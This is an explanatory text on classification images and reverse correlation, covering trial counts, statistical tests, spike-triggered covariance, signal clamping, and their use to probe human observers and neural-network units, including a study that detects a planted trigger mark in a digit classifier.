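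Non-Gaussian noise can distort the recovered template even when the pixels are uncorrelated. Suppose three pixels are each randomly set to +1 or −1, and the template is proportional to (3, 1, 1) with a criterion of zero. The second and third pixels together can never outweigh the first, so the answer always follows the first pixel and the classification image is proportional to (1, 0, 0). The image correctly shows what affects the answer under this noise, but it doesn't match the template. The distortion is small when a template spreads its weight over many pixels, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian.

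Noise in an image file can only be approximately Gaussian, because brightness can't go below black or above white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the background is medium gray (0.5), a standard deviation of 0.15 keeps more than 99.9% of values within the range. With much stronger noise, many values would be clipped to pure black or white.

### Combining the four kinds of trial

In an experiment with two stimuli and two answers, every trial falls into one of four groups. In *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002) combine them as

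C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB)

Each term is the mean noise field for one group of trials, with the stimulus as the first letter of the subscript and the answer as the second. For example, N_BA is the mean noise on trials where the experimenter showed B and the observer answered "A". Averaging within each stimulus keeps the signals out of the result. The formula adds the two means for "A" answers because their noise points along the template, and subtracts the two for "B" answers because their noise points the opposite way.

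Ahumada had used the same rule in 1996 without a proof. The images from error trials looked clearer than those from correct trials, so the difference of averages seemed better than the difference of sums, because it gives the rarer errors as much total weight as the correct answers. Ahumada called the choice arbitrary at the time but later showed that it is close to optimal when the two stimuli are equally common and the observer makes errors on both equally often.

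Errors are informative because the noise has to overcome the signal to cause one. When an observer is correct on a proportion p of trials, the mean noise shifts along the template in proportion to 1/p on correct trials and 1/(1 − p) on error trials. At 75% correct, the shift is three times as large on error trials. The information about the template in a single trial grows with the square of the shift, so one error provides as much information as nine correct answers, and errors provide three quarters of the total information despite being a quarter of the trials.

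### How many trials it takes

Murray, Bennett and Sekuler also give a formula for the quality of the result:

SNR = n · g(d′/2)² / [G(d′/2)·G(−d′/2)] · σ_N² / (σ_N² + σ_Z²)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared length of the expected classification image divided by the error variance of a single pixel. Here n is the number of trials, g(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and G(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x. The formula assumes that the two stimuli are equally common and that the observer has no bias toward either answer, so G(d′/2) is the proportion of correct answers and G(−d′/2) is the proportion of errors.

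The formula follows from the shifts in the mean noise. Let p be the proportion correct, q the proportion of errors, g the value g(d′/2), and k the ratio σ_N²/√(σ_N² + σ_Z²). The mean noise moves along the template by kg/p on correct trials and kg/q on errors. The signs in C make the shifts from all four groups add up, so the expected image has length 2kg(1/p + 1/q), which equals 2kg/(pq) because p + q = 1. Each group's mean has an error variance of about σ_N² divided by the group's number of trials. Each of the two correct groups has np/2 trials and each of the two error groups has nq/2, so the variances add up to 4σ_N²/(npq). Dividing the squared length by this variance gives n · g²/(pq) · σ_N²/(σ_N² + σ_Z²).

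The last factor accounts for internal noise. If an observer's internal noise is as strong as the external noise, the factor is 2, so the experiment needs twice as many trials. A deterministic network has no internal noise, so its factor is 1.

When the experimenter tests a linear unit with noise on a plain gray background, there are no correct answers and d′ = 0. The middle factor is then g(0)²/G(0)² = 2/π, or about 0.637, so the SNR for the whole image after n trials is 0.637n. For the SNR to average 1 per pixel, the total must equal the number of pixels, which is 784 for a 28 by 28 image and 50,176 for a 224 by 224 grayscale image, a common input size for photograph classifiers. Dividing by 0.637 gives about 1,230 trials for the small image and 79,000 for the large one. Three color channels with independent noise would raise the 79,000 to about 236,000.

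Adding a signal makes matters worse, because the observer makes fewer errors:

| Proportion correct | d′ | Middle factor | Trials, 28 × 28 | Trials, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.637 | 1,230 | 79,000 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.539 | 1,460 | 93,000 |
| 95% | 3.29 | 0.224 | 3,500 | 224,000 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 0.072 | 10,900 | 699,000 |

People usually need some signal in the noise to stay on task, and keeping them at 75% correct loses little information. A classifier tested on clear pictures may be right 99% of the time, in which case most trials would reveal little about its template.

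At an average SNR of 1 per pixel, the expected image and the error have equal strength, so the estimate is still rough and correlates with the true template at about 0.71. A correlation of 0.95 takes roughly nine times as many trials, or about 730,000 for the large image, which is feasible for a network but not for a person. Coarser noise requires fewer trials. If every block of 8 by 8 pixels in the large image shares one noise value, there are again only 784 weights to estimate. Each is the sum of the template's weights within a block, however, so fine stripes may cancel out.

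Osses and colleagues report that two kinds of noise produce auditory classification images more efficiently than white noise. Both have the same flat average spectrum as white noise but larger fluctuations over time.

### Testing the map

A classification image contains random speckle even if the observer ignores the picture, so a researcher needs to test which pixels differ from chance. The standard error of each pixel in C is σ_N·√(1/n_AA + 1/n_BA + 1/n_AB + 1/n_BB), where each n is the number of trials in that group. Dividing a pixel's value by its standard error gives a z-score. With 50,176 pixels and the usual 5% cutoff, about 2,500 pixels would pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pixels, which raises the required z-score to about 4.9. If the SNR averages 1 per pixel and the template spreads its weight evenly, a typical pixel has a z-score of only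 about 1, so hardly any would pass. Ahumada smoothed the 1996 image before testing it, which pools evidence from neighboring pixels but loses fine detail.

Testing a specific hypothesis takes far less data than mapping a template, because mapping requires estimating every weight separately. If the explanation is precise enough to write down as a template, the researcher can multiply C by it pixel by pixel, add up the products, and test the sum. With the correct template and a deterministic linear unit, the sum reaches five standard errors after about 40 trials, regardless of image size.

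Passing this test shows only that the hypothesized template overlaps with the real one. Given enough trials, a template for a round rim would probably pass the test on a dial detector. Ahumada proposes tests based on how often the observer agrees with a noise-free simulation that uses the hypothesized template. For a deterministic linear unit with d′ = 0 and a criterion at the midpoint, the expected agreement is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two templates and arccos is in radians. Uncorrelated templates agree on 50% of trials, templates correlated at 0.9 agree on about 86%, and only the correct template reaches 100%. The disagreements are also useful because they identify stimuli on which the explanation fails.

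### Generalized linear and additive models

Averaging noise fields is only one way to estimate a template. Knoblauch and Maloney proposed fitting a *generalized linear model*, which predicts the probability of each answer from the noise on that trial:

P("A") = F(N·β + b)

Here β is the classification image, b is a constant that depends on which stimulus was shown, and F, which serves as the psychometric function, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the β and b that make the recorded answers most probable. The model describes the probability of each answer given the noise, so it does not require the noise to follow a particular distribution.

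Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) used this freedom to study speech in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. Three French speakers, two of them co-authors, each heard 10,000 noisy recordings of "aba" or "ada" and pressed a button to say which it was. The program adjusted the loudness of the speech relative to the noise throughout to keep accuracy near 75%. The researchers described the noise on each trial by its power in 46 frequency bands and 30 time bins, which gave 1,380 values per trial. Power values of this kind don't follow a bell curve.

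With that many weights, they expected the most probable β to be too noisy to interpret, because it would fit chance patterns in the particular trials. So they added a penalty on differences between neighboring weights. A *generalized additive model* applies the same idea by making the weights a smooth function of position, built from a limited number of simple curves. The smoothed maps confirmed that listeners rely on a brief change in the voice's second resonance, the cue that speech researchers had identified in the 1950s using synthetic speech.

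Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a listener, but it may be wrong for a unit in a network. The curve detectors respond strongly to small lines perpendicular to the curve, and a strong smoothness penalty would blur those lines. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the penalty strength at which the model best predicts trials left out of the fit.

Networks also pose a problem that people don't. If a linear unit is deterministic, some β separates its "A" and "B" trials perfectly, and doubling that β makes the recorded answers even more probable, so the weights grow without limit during fitting. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this. Classifiers also choose among many categories, and *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews methods for more than two possible answers.

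The predictors can also be image properties other than pixels. Pilipenko and colleagues measured how much each noise patch resembled stripes at each combination of 19 orientations and 15 spatial frequencies, and related those 285 values to the observers' answers. They used pairs of filters that are insensitive to the exact sideways position of the stripes, so using pixels as predictors would have missed what these values capture. But the experimenter again has to choose the properties. Filters for neighboring orientations also overlap, so their values are correlated, and estimating the effect of each one separately tends to make the tuning look broader than it is.

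### Using the graded response

Turning a unit's activation into "A" or "B" discards most of the measurement. Neurophysiologists usually keep the graded response by computing a *spike-triggered average*. They show an animal random flicker, count a neuron's electrical pulses (spikes), and average the stimuli, weighting each by the number of spikes that came just after it. If rᵢ is the number of spikes after noise field Nᵢ, the average is Σ rᵢNᵢ / Σ rᵢ. Researchers have mapped neurons in the retina and the first visual area of the brain this way.

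An artificial unit can have negative activations, in which case the sum in the denominator might come out close to zero. It is safer to subtract the mean response r̄ and divide by the variance of the noise:

estimate = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)Nᵢ / (n·σ_N²)

Averaging noise fields weighted by a linear unit's activation recovers its template including its scale, which binary answers can't reveal. With n noise fields, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) summed over pixels is about n, compared with 0.637n for binary answers, so binary answers require about 57% more trials to reach the same SNR. For a 28 by 28 image, the average reaches an SNR of 1 per pixel after 784 noise fields, while least-squares regression on 785 recovers a deterministic linear unit's template exactly, apart from rounding error. Unlike the average, regression corrects for chance correlations between pixels in a finite sample.

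A researcher with access to the network has another option, the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the unit's response changes with each pixel. For a linear unit the gradient is the template, and one calculation yields all of it. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a connection for units in general. They compare SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture, with a method that fits a linear model to the network's output on such copies. With Gaussian noise and enough samples, the two give the same map:

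average gradient = Σ⁻¹ · cov(x, f(x))

Here x is the noisy picture, f(x) is the output, and cov(x, f(x)) lists the covariance of each pixel with the output. The right-hand side is reverse correlation with the correction for correlated noise. *GLIME* (2023) derives the same identity for white noise and adds that the map approaches the ordinary gradient at the original picture as the noise shrinks to zero. So for a nonlinear unit, reverse correlation gives an average of many local templates.

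The gradient method, SmoothGrad, usually converges with fewer samples than the linear fit. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels for SmoothGrad, but somewhat faster than the number of pixels for the linear fit. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

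Researchers often have little reason to estimate a template from noise alone for a unit inside an open network, where gradients are available. Reverse correlation is useful when gradients are unavailable or uninformative. A final yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the answer. A model behind a commercial interface may return only answers. Researchers can't read gradients from people either, so a researcher who wants to compare a person's template with a network's has to run the same noisy trials on both.

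### The causal claim that random noise supports

Reverse correlation is an experiment, despite its name. The noise comes from a random number generator, so nothing in the network or the world can influence both the noise and the response. Sorting photographs by activation also groups stimuli by response, but the differences between the photographs were not randomized. For a binary answer on a fixed background, the mean noise on "A" trials minus the mean noise on "B" trials equals the covariance between noise and answer divided by P("A")·P("B"). Setting each pixel at random and recording how the answer changed would give the same covariance.

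Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, explain that if a stimulus and a brain signal are statistically dependent, the stimulus affects the signal, the signal affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Randomizing the stimulus rules out the last two. White noise randomizes every pixel independently, so a 224 by 224 image amounts to 50,176 small randomized experiments run at once. Correlated noise is still random, but its pixels don't vary independently, so separating their effects depends on the statistical correction.

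A reliable positive weight therefore supports only the claim that brightening this pixel raises the unit's response on average, with this background and this kind of noise. Weichwald and colleagues point out that such an experiment can't separate direct from indirect effects. In a network, a pixel's effect on a deep unit always passes through earlier units, and the map doesn't show which ones.

A weight near zero is weaker evidence, even with many trials. Weichwald and colleagues infer from a lack of dependence that a stimulus has no effect, but an average can hide dependence. A nonlinear unit that responds equally to a light bar and a dark one would have a blank classification image, because the effects of brightening each pixel cancel on average.

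If the unit is linear, its template fixes its response to every possible image, including photographs unlike any of the noise, and the researcher can check this by predicting responses to new pictures. The template is still a list of weights, and calling it "a detector of round rims" adds an interpretation. A unit with a ring of positive weights would respond to a rim, but also to a ring of separate dots or an evenly bright patch covering the same area.

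## What reverse correlation finds in deep networks

Averaging noise recovers the template of a linear unit, but most units beyond a network's first layer aren't linear, and for some of them the average is blank. Vision scientists met this problem in *complex cells*, neurons in the first visual area of the brain that respond to stripes of one orientation regardless of their sideways position. The standard description of such a cell is the *energy model*:

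r = (a·x)² + (b·x)²

Here x is the picture, with each pixel measured as a difference from the gray background, and a and b are templates. Both are small patches of stripes with the same orientation and width, but the stripes in b are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. As a grating slides across the patch, a·x varies as A·cos φ and b·x as A·sin φ, so r stays at A². Swapping light and dark turns x into −x, which also leaves r unchanged.

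Random noise produces x and −x equally often, so they cancel in the average if a cell responds equally to both. Samengo and Gollisch (2012) point out in *Spike-triggered covariance* that the spike-triggered average of such a cell is exactly zero, so collecting more trials doesn't help.

### Measuring the spread of the noise

The noise fields that drive an energy unit have no consistent sign along a, but they do have unusually large values of a·x, positive or negative. *Spike-triggered covariance* detects this change in spread. *Features and dimensions*, which applies the method to a motion-sensitive neuron in flies, describes it as a generalization of reverse correlation to several relevant dimensions. For an artificial unit with positive responses and an average of zero, the calculation is

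C = Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ / Σ rᵢ

The term xᵢxᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of pixels in noise field i, so C is the covariance of the noise with each field weighted by the response to it.

Suppose that a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the noise is white and Gaussian with variance σ² at each pixel. The mean response is 2σ². The weighted variance along a is the mean of r·(a·x)² divided by the mean of r. The fourth power of a Gaussian value averages 3σ⁴, so the numerator is 3σ⁴ + σ⁴ = 4σ⁴ and the variance is 2σ². The same holds along b, so weighting by the response doubles the variance within the plane of a and b. Along any direction perpendicular to both, the noise is independent of the response, so its variance stays at σ².

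The *eigenvectors* of C are perpendicular directions that divide up its variance, and each one's *eigenvalue* is the variance along it. Here two eigenvalues equal 2σ² and the rest equal σ². The two eigenvectors with the larger eigenvalue span the plane, but they needn't be a and b themselves. The energy response is the squared length of the picture's projection onto the plane. Any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane give the same total, so no experiment on the unit's responses could single out a and b.

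Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (2006), simulated a cell of this kind with 48 stimulus values and 50,000 stimuli, which produced 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average had no visible structure, but two eigenvalues of the spike-triggered covariance were much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the correct plane. In a simulated energy unit in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the true filter had a correlation of 0.061 with the average and 0.989 with the leading covariance direction.

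Eigenvalues below σ² can reveal patterns that suppress the response. Schwartz and colleagues also simulated a cell in which two patterns suppressed the response to a third, and two eigenvalues fell clearly below the rest. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied the method to units of an artificial network, using 500,000 random color images of 10 by 10 pixels. Much like complex cells, the example units had several excitatory patterns with similar orientations but different phases. They also had suppressive patterns.

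With finite data, chance makes some eigenvalues larger than others. Schwartz and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by shifting the spikes in time so that they no longer match the stimuli, repeating the analysis 1,000 times, and recording the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If a real eigenvalue falls outside the range expected by chance, they remove its direction and test the remaining directions again. With an artificial unit, the researcher can shuffle the responses instead.

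The method needs more data than an average does, since C for a 224 by 224 grayscale picture has about 1.26 billion distinct entries. It also places stricter requirements on the noise. If an experimenter rescales every noise image to the same overall contrast, an image with a large component along a has less contrast left for every other direction, so the variance changes even in directions that the unit ignores. Samengo and Gollisch show that this change is the same in all the ignored directions, which usually leaves the relevant directions distinguishable. With photographs, the change isn't uniform across the ignored directions.

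*Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* avoids the restriction by searching for the directions that carry the most information about the response. The method recovered both dimensions of a model complex cell from natural stimuli. But pixels in natural scenes are so strongly correlated that even a random direction in a space of about 1,000 dimensions often accounts for 60% of the information. A high percentage alone is therefore poor evidence that a direction is the right one.

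For a unit inside an open network, gradients again take much less computation. The gradient of the energy model is 2(a·x)a + 2(b·x)b, which lies in the plane spanned by a and b for every picture, so the gradients at two random pictures normally recover the plane exactly. A unit deep in a classifier may be harder to summarize by either method, because the directions that matter can differ between pictures.

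### White noise in digit and photograph classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the simpler average to whole classifiers. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They gave the network one million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels and averaged the images it assigned to each digit.

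The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits. When Borji and Lin fed all ten averages back into the network, it classified every one correctly except the 8, which it labeled a 2. The network had assigned most of the noise images to 8. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits.

They also used the maps as templates, multiplying each test digit by all ten maps and choosing the class with the largest total. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They repeated the procedure on logistic regression, a linear classifier that was 92.46% accurate on the digits. Its maps did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly.

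Borji and Lin took the digit-like maps as a hint that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does. The comparison with logistic regression seems to be evidence against this. A linear classifier scores images with templates, so reverse correlation should describe it better, and its maps were less recognizable but more useful. The pixels that best separate a 3 from an 8 don't have to outline a 3. A convolutional network also pools neighboring responses, which might make its maps smoother and easier for people to read without making its decisions more like a person's. So a map's resemblance to an object is weak evidence that the network detects the object.

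Borji and Lin scored the maps against the digits' true labels, so the 25.8% accuracy measures how well the maps classify digits, not how well they describe the network. Averages of the training digits, which contain no information about any network, scored 63.1%. Ahumada's test of how often a template agrees with the observer would measure how well the maps describe the network.

Results for photographs were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the maps did not look like their categories and classified 23.71% of test pictures correctly, compared with 28.69% for averages of the training pictures. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because the digits are better aligned than the photographs. Averaging over noise works poorly when a pattern can appear in different places.

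They also tested networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this time with structured noise. The maps from ResNet152 classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. That is 90 of 50,000 photographs instead of the expected 50, a difference that is unlikely to be luck but is too small to be of much use. The network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the categories, so those categories had no map. For two of the other networks, 999 categories each had no map. The test was rather unfavorable, since the networks were trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and the noise images were 32 by 32.

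Borji and Lin ran a more convincing experiment, which tested whether white noise could reveal a planted mark. They put a small cross in the top left corner of half the training zeros and labeled those pictures "1". The trained network did well on clean digits but classified zeros with the cross as ones. The white noise maps showed a strong response in the corner where the cross had been. The method also found marks added to the digit 8 and to CIFAR-10's birds. The average gradient of the classification error showed the mark too, but more faintly. Because the maps could be compared with a mark the experimenters had planted, nobody had to judge whether they looked like digits. However, each mark always appeared in the same place, which is the easiest case for averaging.

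The maps also had some causal effect. Adding a category's map to other digits made the network choose that category 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and adding it to noise did so almost always. The effect was probably stronger on noise because the maps were themselves averages made on noise, which suggests caution about applying them to real digits.

Borji and Lin also computed averages for individual units. The usual activation function outputs zero for all negative inputs, and with it some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave blank maps instead of usable filters. Borji and Lin avoided this by switching to a different function, so these results describe a modified network.

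### Real and illusory contours

Classification images are more informative when theories predict different maps. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) used the Kanizsa square in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*. In this figure, four black disks, each with a wedge cut out, sit at the corners of an invisible square, and people see edges between the disks where there are none. Rotating the disks slightly makes the square look "fat" or "thin". An observer could tell fat from thin using the edges of the wedges alone, or using the illusory contours between the disks. In an earlier experiment with people, the region between the disks influenced their answers even though it contained only noise.

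Baker and colleagues replaced AlexNet's final layer with a single fat-or-thin output. They trained only the weights into that output, using 22,000 pictures in which real curves connected the disks, so that using the region between the disks would improve its accuracy. The network misclassified 2.7% of new pictures. They then lowered the contrast until the network was about 75% correct and ran 100,000 noisy trials with the curves and 100,000 with only the disks.

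The output gave more wrong "fat" answers than wrong "thin" ones, and unequal errors can make a classification image harder to interpret. The researchers therefore also correlated each pixel with the graded value of the output. With real curves, the map showed that both the disks and the curves influenced the output. With disks alone, it showed influence only from the disks and was blank between them.

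The network may still use a region that appears blank, because equal responses to light and dark contours would cancel, as in the energy model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes linearity, and report that preliminary analyses with a general linear model gave similar results. But such a model, fitted to pixel brightness, would also miss these equal responses. Spike-triggered covariance on the region between the disks would be a better check.

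Still, the same kind of average did show an effect in people, and it showed that the network used real curves. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people and this retrained network differ, but weaker evidence for the title's claim about deep convolutional networks in general. People also saw each picture for only 500 milliseconds, and they might have relied more on the disks with more time.

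### Noise with fewer dimensions

Most white-noise trials show patterns irrelevant to anything a trained network would have learned. An experimenter can reduce the number of trials by randomizing a smaller set of properties, but must then assume which properties could matter.

Borji and Lin built such noise from Gabor patterns, small patches of stripes that fade toward their edges. They described each of 60,000 training digits as a weighted sum of 960 patterns and found 250 combinations that accounted for 96.1% of the variation in the weights. Each noise image was a random mixture of those combinations. The maps looked more like digits than before, and their accuracy as templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%.

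The choice of noise explains at least part of the resemblance. An average of these images can only be a mixture of combinations common in digits. If the network also relied on fine speckle, the map could not show it. Results on CIFAR-10 support this concern, because the Gabor maps looked more like their categories but classified fewer pictures correctly (21.67% compared with 23.71%).

Borji and Lin also trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses pictures and redraws them, just long enough to produce faint traces of digits. Random outputs from this network gave recognizable maps after only about 100 pictures. But if some pictures already contain faint 3s, any reasonably accurate classifier will label those pictures as 3s, and their average will look like a 3 however the classifier works.

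Researchers can also randomize named properties. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated realistic faces from parameters for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. On each of 1,800 trials, participants saw six random faces, chose the one most similar to a colleague they knew, and rated the similarity. The researchers then related the parameters to the ratings to produce a template of the colleague's face as each of the 14 participants remembered it.

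The researchers then repeated the analysis for five networks they had trained on faces from the same generator. The networks did not rate faces, so the researchers used a linear model to predict each participant's ratings from a network's activations and treated the predictions as the network's answers. The resulting templates therefore show which information in the network can predict a person's ratings, not which information the network uses for its own task.

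The most human-like templates came from an autoencoder trained to draw the front view of a face seen from any angle. A much simpler model, based on 512 patterns of variation in the pixels, predicted the original ratings almost as well as the best networks. On new kinds of pictures, the autoencoder matched people's choices much better than the pixel model when faces were turned 30° to either side, but slightly worse when faces were aged to 80.

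The face generator makes a map easy to interpret because its parameters have known meanings. Using it also means assuming that the relevant differences between faces are differences in those parameters. If the generator never varied the background or hairstyle, the map would not show that a network identified people by either one.

The experimenter can also randomize the features of a second network, by drawing random values for the channels of one of its middle layers and adjusting a picture until it produces roughly those values. The picture is a jumble of textures and object parts in which no object is clear, and the observer reports what it resembles. Such a layer might have 1,024 channels, far fewer than a picture has pixels, and many of the channels respond to patterns that are closer to nameable things than single pixels are. But the answer can only be a combination of features that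 the second network learned. If its training pictures included an unusual number of dogs, fur and snouts will be easier to find than other textures. If the observer is a network with similar training, both networks may also lack the same features.

### Random masks

Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can take a real picture and randomly hide parts of it. The *Bubbles* method shows the picture through small round openings with soft edges, in new random places on each trial. In its simplest form, the importance of a pixel is

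mean response when the pixel is visible − mean response when it is hidden

This is reverse correlation with a random mask instead of random brightness. As with random noise, the difference reflects a causal effect, in this case the effect of revealing the pixel along with the surrounding pixels that the same opening reveals.

Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018), applied Bubbles to a network that identified 2,000 computer-generated faces with 99% accuracy. They split each face into five layers, from fine detail to coarse shading, and placed openings in each layer separately. They varied the number of openings from 200 to 2,000 in steps of 200 and ran 12,000 trials at each step. For every pixel, they measured how much knowing whether it was visible reduced uncertainty about whether the network answered correctly.

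In the second finest layer, the network relied on details of the eyebrows and nose, while in the two coarsest it seemed to use most of the face. The researchers compared this with a class activation map, which estimates important regions from activity in a network's last convolutional layer. The map highlighted similar regions but could not separate fine details from coarse shading.

Bubbles is closely related to *mask-based attribution*, in which researchers hide parts of a picture and score each part by how much the network's output changes. If the masks are random and the response is the network's score for a category, the two calculations are essentially the same. A simpler version, occlusion, hides one patch at a time. Like a sweep of one property from a single starting point, it misses interactions.

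Suppose a unit responds fully if either eye in a picture is visible. Hiding one eye changes nothing, so occlusion gives both eyes a score of zero. With random masks that reveal each eye independently with probability p, revealing the left eye raises the mean response from p to 1, an effect of 1 − p. For a unit that responds only if both eyes are visible, the effect is p. The two units therefore have identical maps at p = 0.5. Their maps differ at other values of p, which is a good reason to vary the number of openings, as Xu and colleagues did. The researcher can also sort the trials by whether both eyes, one or neither was visible, and calculate the interaction effect, which is −1 for the first unit and 1 for the second.

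Mapping the image regions people use takes many trials. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, collected about 36,000 human responses to map 40 photographs. They then showed people pictures that kept only the regions marked as useful in these Bubbles maps. At one setting, people recognized 83% of these pictures, compared with 93% of pictures that kept the whole object and removed the background. But the Bubbles pictures better predicted which of the original photographs people found easy or hard, with a consistency of 0.56, compared with 0.38 for the whole-object pictures. High accuracy on a masked picture therefore shows that it contains enough information for recognition, but not necessarily the information people normally use.

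Muzellec and colleagues also computed attribution maps for 11 kinds of network with 12 methods. For the same photograph, maps varied far more between methods than between separately trained copies of a network, so any single map partly reflects the method that produced it. Bubbles also requires arbitrary choices, such as the size of the openings and the gray that fills the hidden area. It can show which regions affect a unit, but not which properties of those regions matter. A map that highlights a clock's rim shows that hiding the rim changes the unit's response, but the unit could be responding to the rim's curvature, its color or its contrast with the wall.

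### Vision transformers and language models

Classification-image studies of vision transformers and language models seem to be very rare or nonexistent. Gorton and Mohan and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features with drawn curves and gratings rather than noise. In the closest recent work, *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), Lin, Qin and colleagues gave white noise to DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three generations of vision transformers trained without labels. They looked for structure in the response that the noise could not have supplied, rather than relating the response to the noise.

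White noise has no pattern that extends across patches, but in all three models, responses along a few directions in the last layer varied smoothly or regularly across the image. To measure how much of this variation was shared between noise images, Lin and colleagues compared the average responses to two sets of four images. About 22% of the variation across patches recurred in DINO, 76% in DINOv2 and 95% in DINOv3. Very little of DINOv3's response to white noise therefore depends on which noise image it receives, which is a concern for anyone planning reverse correlation on such models.

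The recurring directions also matter for photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3 model, 13 directions accounted for 65% of the variation between patches. Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down before grouping similar patches to find the main object in a picture, which raised the success rate on one set of photographs from 42.5% to 68.1%. In DINOv2, scaling down 62 directions raised it from 47.7% to 65.4%. Scaling down the same number of random directions did not help in either model.

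They next added DINOv3's recurring pattern to the activations of DINO, which is better at this task, and DINO's performance fell to DINOv3's level. It fell just as far when they shuffled the pattern's positions, which destroyed its smooth waves but kept its directions and strength. The waves had led the researchers to the directions responsible for the drop, but the shape of the waves did not cause it. Without the shuffled control, the researchers could easily have concluded that it did.

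For language models, even choosing the noise is difficult. Words can't be varied slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and a prompt of independently random words is mostly nonsense. Adding Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent each word lets the usual mathematics apply, but the resulting inputs correspond to no text. Randomly deleting words, as Bubbles hides pixels, leaves real words, but deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while deleting "very" hardly changes it. Choosing randomly between prepared alternatives, such as "clock" or "sundial" in one position and "old" or "new" in another, keeps the prompt readable but limits the experiment to the alternatives that someone thought to write.

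## Separating a feature from its position and size

Borji and Lin's planted cross was easy to find with white noise because it always appeared in the same corner. Many units respond to a pattern at any of several places, which vision scientists call *position uncertainty*. The term comes from experiments where people know what a target looks like but not where it will appear. Researchers usually call a unit invariant when it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. The brain-imaging study *Uncertainty and Invariance in the Human Visual Cortex* describes the visual areas that handle objects as a cascade of decision stages in which uncertainty and invariance increase together.

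### Why averaging smears the template

A simple model of such a unit applies one template at every place and outputs the largest result:

r = max over k of (Tₖ·x)

Here x is the picture and Tₖ is the template centered on place k. Convolutional networks do something very similar in max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a channel's responses in each neighborhood.

Take a row of five pixels and the template (−1, 2, −1), which responds best to one light pixel with a dark pixel on each side. The template fits in the row at three places. On each trial only the winning copy affects the response, so with white Gaussian noise, averaging the noise fields weighted by response gives a mixture of the three copies, each weighted by how often it wins. The middle copy wins about 38% of the time and each outer copy about 31%. The resulting map is

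(−0.31, 0.23, 0.15, 0.23, −0.31)

The map looks like a template for a light bar three pixels wide, but the unit responds best to a bar one pixel wide. More trials would make the estimated width more precise but would not correct it. The map is also much fainter than the unit's template, with a largest weight of about 0.3 instead of 2.

### Signal clamping

Tjan and Nandy proposed a remedy in *Classification images with uncertainty* (2006). The experimenter adds a strong signal at a known place, so that the template at that place wins on nearly every trial. They call this *signal clamping*. In the five-pixel example, suppose the experimenter adds (−1, 2, −1), multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise, at the middle place. The middle copy then wins about 98% of the time, and the map becomes

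(−0.01, −0.96, 1.94, −0.96, −0.01)

This is very close to the true template.

When the observer chooses between two categories, errors give the clearest map. If an observer who has to tell an O from an X is shown a strong O at a known place and answers "X", the noise probably either weakened the O or created something like an X in any of the places where the observer might have seen one. When the noise from these errors is averaged, the weakening of the O leaves a sharp negative copy of the O template at the known place. The accidental X's appear in different places, so they average to a faint blur.

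Tjan and Nandy therefore advise against the usual practice of combining all the stimulus-response groups into one map, because that mixes the sharp image with the haze. They supported the method with mathematical analysis, simulations and experiments on people. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* reports that it worked well in various tasks of detecting a target or telling two targets apart. The signal must be weak enough that the observer makes some errors, because the method needs error trials. This is less of a problem with a network unit, because its graded response lets the experimenter use every trial.

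The width of the haze also shows how far the uncertainty extends. In the five-pixel example, the map from noise alone covers five pixels and the template covers three, so the template must have been applied at 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 places.

*Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic, non-linearity* (Neri, 2010) tested both ideas on people. On each trial, ten observers saw two rows of 27 vertical bars of random brightness and chose the row in which a single bar, the target, had been made brighter. Markers showed the range of 1, 3, 9 or 27 bars in which the target could appear. Over more than 110,000 trials, the plain maps spread out as the range widened, and at the widest range they were about a tenth as strong as at the narrowest. When Neri used only the rows that contained the target and aligned their noise to the target's position, sharp peaks returned at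 every range.

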